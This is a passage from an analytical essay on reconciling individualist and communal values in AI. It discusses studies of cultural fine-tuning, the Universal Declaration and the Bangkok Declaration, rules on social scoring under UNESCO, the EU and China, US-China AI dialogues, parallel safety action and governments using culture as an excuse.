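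Favouring one group probably did little harm to the others because the model reads a profile of each user before predicting what that user wants. It can learn more about family-centred patients without getting worse at predicting what the rest want. The groups were competing for the researchers' questions rather than over what the model should say to everyone. Ding and colleagues mainly measured how well the model predicted preferences, and a model can predict a patient's wishes accurately without following them.

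### Evidence that cultural training flattens differences

The most direct evidence of a trade-off comes from *Aligned but Flattened*, in which Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six open models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, to imitate answers to the World Values Survey. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The models then answered 31 survey questions as people from 14 countries, with each person described by details such as region, age, sex, class and education.

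The experiments measured alignment and diversity, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Alignment is how closely a model's answers match those of the people it is imitating. On questions with ordered options, a close answer earns partial credit. Diversity uses the same scoring to measure how much a model's answers differ when it imitates people from different countries.

Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell sharply. Mistral's model gained the most alignment. Google's Gemma 2 gained about 2 points of alignment, and one version of it lost 17 of its 17.5 points of diversity.

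*Ranges across the six models*

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity between countries | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Different options chosen per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |
| Answers matching the most common human answer | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |

The scoring is part of the explanation. If 60 per cent of people give one answer and a model has no information about which people do, always giving that answer matches 60 per cent of them. Picking answers at random in the population's 60–40 proportions matches only 52 per cent, as with the proportional assistant. A model with too little information about individuals therefore scores higher by always giving the majority's answer.

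But copying the majority doesn't explain every result. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time. The paper suggests that this was a safe middle option, close to most people's views. By the paper's own scoring rule, however, always answering "somewhat" would have done better, because more than half of respondents chose it. On this question, the models lost diversity without reaching the best available alignment.

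Some people were worse off on both measures. For one Nigerian profile, alignment fell in every family of models, in the worst case from 51.5 to 37.6. An average that rises despite such losses, like the pooled 58 per cent, does not show who became worse off.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang found a trade-off between alignment and diversity, but their definitions of the two don't make it inevitable. A model that predicted every respondent perfectly would score 100 for alignment and 37.9 for diversity. They trained their models on only 20 respondents per country, with a single pass through the data, and did not try preference training or any method that keeps groups separate. More informative profiles or better training might therefore recover much of the lost diversity. The researchers suspect a deeper cause, that fine-tuning squeezes cultural information into a narrow part of the network.

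### Evidence that joint training helps

Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) report a more encouraging result in *AlignCultura*. They built a set of 1,500 English questions about culture and used it to compare models on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. In all nine models tested, pursuing all three goals together gave better results than pursuing any one or two of them.

For the best of the culturally fine-tuned models, an AI judge preferred 64.7 per cent of answers when helpfulness was the only goal and 80.1 per cent when all three goals applied. Unsafe or culturally insensitive answers fell from 23.3 per cent with harmlessness as the only goal to 9.4 per cent with all three. The honesty score rose from 58.9 with honesty as the only goal to 76.7 with all three. Results on each goal were better with all three goals than with that goal alone, so on these questions the goals seem to support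 one another rather than compete.

However, the questions gave the values little chance to conflict. Just over half concerned festivals and markets. In the paper's example, someone asks whether every family gathering should serve alcohol, and an answer can be helpful, harmless and honest at once by saying that customs vary and the host should consider the guests.

Kashyap and colleagues also filtered out the hard cases. They used an AI model to check each reference answer against the three goals and kept only answers that met all three. They dropped a question if repeated attempts failed, which removed 269 of the 1,769 questions. Some of the failures were surely factual errors. But such a filter would also tend to remove questions like the dying woman's, where her children consider the honest answer harmful.

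It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from training. Kashyap and colleagues say that the models answered without training on the task, yet they list training times for each combination of goals. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers presumably could not retrain, showed the same pattern, so the instructions in the prompt may have produced the improvement. Kashyap and colleagues also say that pursuing the goals jointly is not enough to capture contested norms. Even their best culturally fine-tuned model made at least one cultural mistake, such as stereotyping, in 36.4 per cent of its answers.

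### Separate replies and shared rules

All these studies score recommendations or answers to questions. This makes the conflict look easier to resolve than it is in governance, because an assistant can give two users different replies. If it correctly identifies who wants X and who wants Y, everyone can get the answer they value at 1. But legislators deciding whether medical assistants must answer patients' questions have to choose X, Y or something like Z for everyone, unless the law lets patients or hospitals choose. In the example, no single answer is worth more than 0.7 to both groups.

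Even when each person gets a separate reply, Sen's conflict can return if relatives care what the assistant tells the rest of the family. The researchers in these experiments measured how well answers matched the person or group they were meant for, but not whether a daughter would accept her mother getting a different answer.

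## Agreements between governments with different values

Governments negotiating a common text can settle a conflict of values in it, choose a phrase that each side may read in its own way, or leave the matter to each state. Diplomats tend to call all three results consensus.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the commission that drafted it, and the Chinese scholar and diplomat P. C. Chang was a vice-chair.

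An early draft of the first article described people as endowed with reason. Chang wanted the article to reflect more than Western philosophy, so he proposed adding the Confucian idea of *ren*, a feeling for other people, which he rendered literally as "two-man-mindedness". The drafters wrote "conscience", which loses most of his meaning. He had more success in keeping out claims that human rights come from God or nature. When some delegates wanted to include them, Chang answered that China's large population had ideals different from those of the Christian West, that he had not asked to write those ideals into the text, and that he hoped others would show the same restraint.

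The Declaration therefore lists rights without explaining where they come from. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who contributed to a UNESCO inquiry into the basis of human rights, described a meeting where someone was amazed that champions of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list. They replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Charles Taylor later started from this remark in developing his idea of unforced consensus. Maritain also warned, in a passage quoted less often, that liberals and communists might sign the same list but would apply it differently, because each would rank the rights by a different supreme value.

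Article 29 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that everyone has duties to the community, because a person can develop fully only there. An earlier draft had placed this near the beginning. P. C. Chang, one of the drafters, argued for moving it to the end because he thought limits on rights should not come before the rights themselves. The article also allows governments to limit rights only by law, and only to protect other people's rights or to meet the just requirements of morality, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society. This settles part of the conflict, since a ruler cannot simply invoke the good of the group, but "morality" and "general welfare" leave each government a lot of discretion.

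In the diagnosis case, the mother could cite Article 19 of the Declaration, which includes a freedom to seek and receive information, and her children could cite Article 16, which calls the family the "natural and fundamental group unit of society". But Article 16 entitles the family to protection without giving it authority over its members, so the mother has the stronger case under the text.

### The Bangkok Declaration

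Asian governments met in Bangkok in the spring of 1993 to prepare for a world conference on human rights in Vienna. In their declaration, they accepted that human rights are universal, but added that governments must consider them in light of "national and regional particularities and various historical, cultural and religious backgrounds". They also stressed sovereignty and non-interference, and discouraged donors from making aid depend on human rights.

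In June the Vienna conference reused the phrase about particularities almost word for word, but in a subordinate clause saying that governments must bear them in mind. The main clause gave defenders of universal rights what they wanted, a duty on every state to protect all human rights, whatever its political, economic or cultural system. The Asian governments still got their own wording into a text that the whole conference adopted. The sentence does not explain what a government may do differently after bearing its culture in mind, so the delegates had mostly avoided the dispute.

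### Agreement without a theory

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a more hopeful account of such texts in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People who cannot agree on a general theory can often agree on a particular result. For example, one person may want to protect a rare plant because God created it, and another because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought they were often wise to leave their theories out of the law. The state can then decide a case against one side without rejecting that side's whole outlook. The law can also change more easily as people's views change. He accepted that such an agreement may still be unjust.

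People can also accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein noted that constitutions often contain such principles. They help get a constitution adopted, but they postpone the argument until somebody has to apply them. The Universal Declaration's ban on slavery is clear about what a government should do, whatever its reasons for signing, but its reference to "morality" leaves that open.

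Even a concrete agreement may give little guidance on cases that nobody foresaw, and AI produces many of them. The signatories then have to go back to their different reasons for signing.

### How UNESCO ranks rights and community

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. They included China but not the United States, which had left UNESCO in 2018.

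UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence sets out four values: respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity; the environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". A draft of September 2020 had called the last value "living in harmony and peace". The member states dropped harmony from the heading and added justice, but they kept a strongly communal passage underneath. It says that "every human belongs to a greater whole", which thrives when all its parts can thrive, and calls for an "uncalculated bond of solidarity". A Confucian or a defender of ubuntu could readily endorse this passage.

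The Recommendation does not rank its values. It acknowledges that they may conflict, and calls for an assessment of each situation that respects proportionality and complies with human rights. Rights are therefore both one of the values to weigh and a limit on how anyone may weigh them, while solidarity is only a value to weigh. A government that restricts a right for the sake of social peace must show that the restriction has a lawful basis and is reasonable, necessary and proportionate, but a government that disturbs social peace by upholding a right does not have to provide a similar justification.

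This is a mild ranking. If the dying woman's claim to her results counts as a human right, a hospital would have to justify letting her family decide, but would not have to justify asking her. The Recommendation also opposes harming or subordinating any "human community" as well as any person, which goes further than a list of purely individual rights.

### Social scoring under three sets of rules

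A social score is a rating of a person's conduct that an authority or company uses to decide how to treat them. Liberal critics argue that such scores let the state punish people for being unpopular or odd. Supporters reply that without scores, honest people suffer because of those who cheat. China's State Council made a similar argument in 2014, when it published a plan for a social credit system to promote sincerity and a harmonious society.

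The UNESCO text is unusually direct in stating that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". But it defines neither term, and "should" creates no legal duty. That probably helps explain how China could join in adopting it.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some social scoring since February 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. An ordinary credit check can fall outside the ban. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

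China has no equivalent ban. Its social credit system consists largely of official records and blacklists, many of which need no AI, rather than the single national score for every citizen that people often imagine. The best-known list names people who fail to obey court judgments, such as orders to pay a debt, and the courts can stop them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. A few cities, including Rongcheng in Shandong province, have given residents points. In December 2020 the State Council's General Office tried to restrain local agencies by requiring a basis in law or central policy for every penalty and telling agencies to keep penalties relevant and proportionate. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also lets people refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

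| | UNESCO Recommendation | EU AI Act | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on social scoring | Opposes it without defining it | Bans it if the resulting treatment is unrelated or disproportionate | Permit it with a legal or policy basis, relevance and proportion |
| Legal force | None | Fines; courts can review official decisions | Binding on agencies, which answer mainly to higher authorities |

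The European and Chinese tests share the ideas of relevance and proportion, so they are closer on paper than the usual contrast suggests, but the two sides disagree about how to apply them. A Chinese court can argue that a ban on flying is relevant to an unpaid debt because the debtor could have used the fare to repay the creditor, while a European regulator might see travel as a separate part of life. The two sides also differ over who can overrule the state. A Chinese agency can rely on a central policy document, whereas a European authority may have to defend its decision before an independent court.

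UNESCO's members chose wording that avoided the conflict, while the EU and China each settled it with their own rules. Those rules can coexist as long as the scores stay inside each side's borders, but this does little for a Chinese citizen who would prefer the European rule.

### Geneva and Shanghai

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. An American official promoted adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment" in her speech. The European Union asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

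The meeting could bring such differences into the open but could not resolve them, because the UN had designed it as a forum without negotiations. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had proposed in January that it lead to a negotiated roadmap. Governments would agree on how to test and document advanced models, and would make their national rules work together while keeping their sovereignty. Most of this leaves values to each state, except for a declaration on information that would include safeguards for elections. Governments that do not hold competitive elections would have trouble signing it unless the wording were very loose. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the UN has not yet authorised a third.

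In the same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Mahoney (2026), a politics professor in Shanghai writing in the state-run Global Times, presents it as a way to keep AI from making cultures alike, drawing on the conference phrase "mutual learning among civilizations". On this view, civilisations need protection, and in practice governments speak for them. In the same set of commentaries, Herve Azoulay asks for respect for national sovereignty and diverse models of development, but also for universally accepted rules. If every state keeps its own model wherever the models differ, the universal rules can cover only what states already share.

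The organisation's public appeal is largely practical. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and several regional cooperation centres. A government can want these whatever it thinks about the individual and the group, so 29 signatures are weak evidence of shared values. Washington has its own coalition. Tanner and colleagues report that in June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. A country that can join either group has a better fallback when it bargains with the other.

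### One dialogue with two names

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, and they held the first in September, as part of their trade negotiations. At a summit in Washington on 25 September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made the talks more formal. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both governments' statements, which match almost phrase for phrase. Each announces a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. But the White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

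CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The Chinese statement did not include this claim. This shows how two governments can announce the same agreement but describe it differently, although the name itself matters little because everyone knows which technology they mean.

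The word "incident" could cause more trouble. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether it covers a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised the same problem in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November talks. It expected the two sides to start by defining a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, and then to decide which incidents to report and how quickly. In Sunstein's terms, the two governments had accepted a principle and postponed deciding how to apply it.

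The US and Chinese governments had promised another exchange by November. UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the exchange as scheduled for that month, so the dialogue itself had produced no results by then.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let it act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account mentions preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that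 it does not include specific limits on military systems.

The same report discusses whether human involvement would require an officer to approve a whole operation or to confirm every strike. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding would cover far more, but neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

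### Agreement on catastrophes

Some observers think the United States and China can agree on little beyond the worst dangers of AI. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece first published in Forbes, names four: cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape human control. It also reports that several governments are moving towards a shared threshold of about 10²⁶ calculations in training for deciding which models need extra scrutiny. A threshold like this suits Sunstein's approach because people can adopt it without agreeing on why the individual or the group matters.

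The argument is convincing for pandemics and attacks on power grids, which are disasters by either set of values. It is much less convincing for manipulation. A Chinese regulator might count a foreign campaign against the Communist Party as manipulation, while an American court might protect the same campaign as free speech. Governments can therefore agree on a list of risks and still disagree about rights and social order.

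The evidence for convergence is also uneven, ranging from binding laws to a voluntary American programme, a draft bill and a testing framework from a Shanghai laboratory. These suggest that officials and researchers have similar concerns, but not that their governments would accept the same duties. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

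### Acting in parallel

If governments cannot agree on a common rule, each could still make its own AI safer. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each government would act at home for its own security, whatever the other does. They would share some methods for testing models, as long as these improved safety much more than capability. They would also explain their safeguards to each other, since each will otherwise assume that the other has none. Sheehan does not expect them to trust each other, but he thinks officials can learn a lot from whether the other side has clearly thought a risk through.

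Under the proposal, the two sides would accommodate each other's values without changing their own. Sheehan thinks many Chinese AI regulations conflict with American ideas about free speech and the state's power over companies, but he also thinks Washington can learn from China's experience with registering and testing models.

Self-interest will not always produce enough safety, however. Suppose a country loses 6 points by adopting a safeguard that prevents 10 points of damage, half of it at home and half in the other country. Acting alone, the country would lose 6 points to avoid 5, so it does nothing. If both countries adopt the safeguard, each loses 6 and avoids 10, for a gain of 4. They need an agreement to do this, and each has to believe that the other will keep it. If 7 of the 10 points of damage fell at home, each country would act without an agreement. Parallel action therefore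 works best for dangers that would badly hurt the country that caused them. Sheehan admits that parallel action may not be enough.

He also rejects bargaining, such as China doing more on safety in return for American chips, because he expects a reluctant concession to produce poor safety work. This rules out trades that could benefit two sides with different priorities. His worry is reasonable where success depends on sustained effort that outsiders cannot easily check. It applies less to concessions they can verify, such as reporting an accident to the other side within 72 hours.

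Parallel action by governments does not protect people from their own government. If a state uses AI to watch its citizens, almost all the harm occurs within its borders, so other governments have little selfish reason to object.

### A South African position

Most countries did not build the AI systems their citizens use. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

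South Africa's approach to AI governance emphasises control over its own data and development. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, contrasts it with a rights-based European model, a market-led American one and a state-centred Chinese one. He describes a draft policy that follows the African Union in stressing digital sovereignty, economic empowerment and data justice. The policy would use AI for inclusive development and resist foreign companies that take data and give little back.

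These labels simplify a great deal. The public values he lists for South Africa include user rights, non-discrimination, safety, transparency and accountability, and are close to those he lists for the European Union. South Africa differs in its concern with who owns the technology and who profits from it. A deal between Washington and Beijing that perfectly balanced individual rights against social harmony would not address that concern.

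South African law also shows that a communal ethic can support an individual right. When the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, in *S v Makwanyane*, several judges relied on ubuntu, reasoning that a community that values its members' humanity should not kill even a murderer. In that case the court did not have to trade individualist values against collectivist ones.

### Culture as an excuse

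Governments have reasons to describe their interests as values. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), Pak-Hang Wong identifies two ways to do this with AI. A government can claim that its culture lacks a value, such as privacy, so nobody there is worse off without it. Or it can claim that its culture holds a conflicting value, for example that state intervention is good. Wong still argues that advocates of human rights have to take cultural values seriously, both to complete their own theory and to make rights work in places where people don't already accept them.

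One way to test a government's appeal to a value is to check whether it applies that value to itself. Confucian harmony includes criticism of rulers, so officials who cite harmony while silencing critics are using only the part that suits them. Western governments deserve the same suspicion. American officials talk about liberty, and light regulation would also benefit American companies. Koenig and Rone (2026) argue in *From tech wars to tech culture wars* that governments and businesses deliberately shape the values in AI systems and try to exploit the fact that these systems carry values. Having an interest does not make a government's claim about its values false, but other negotiators should ask for better evidence than an official's word.

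Even a sincere government does not speak for everyone it governs, and a rule for a whole community tends to miss those who dissent. South Africa's new apartheid government abstained on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, when most of the country's population could not vote. In 1993, Asian non-governmental organisations met in Bangkok just before their governments did. They declared that defending human rights does not encroach on national sovereignty, which was close to the opposite of what their governments were about to sign.

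The consultations before the Geneva dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, which showed a similar gap. Governments were the only group that ranked building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they do not measure public opinion. A government in a poor country may also well be right that its people most need access to AI.

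Citizens sometimes appear to support their government's position. In an online survey of 2,209 people in China, Genia Kostka found that 80 per cent approved of social credit systems (*China's social credit systems and public opinion*, 2019). But when Xu, Kostka and Cao told Chinese students that the system could serve political repression, support fell significantly (*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, 2022). Some of the approval a government could present as its culture's preference may therefore come from its control over what people hear.
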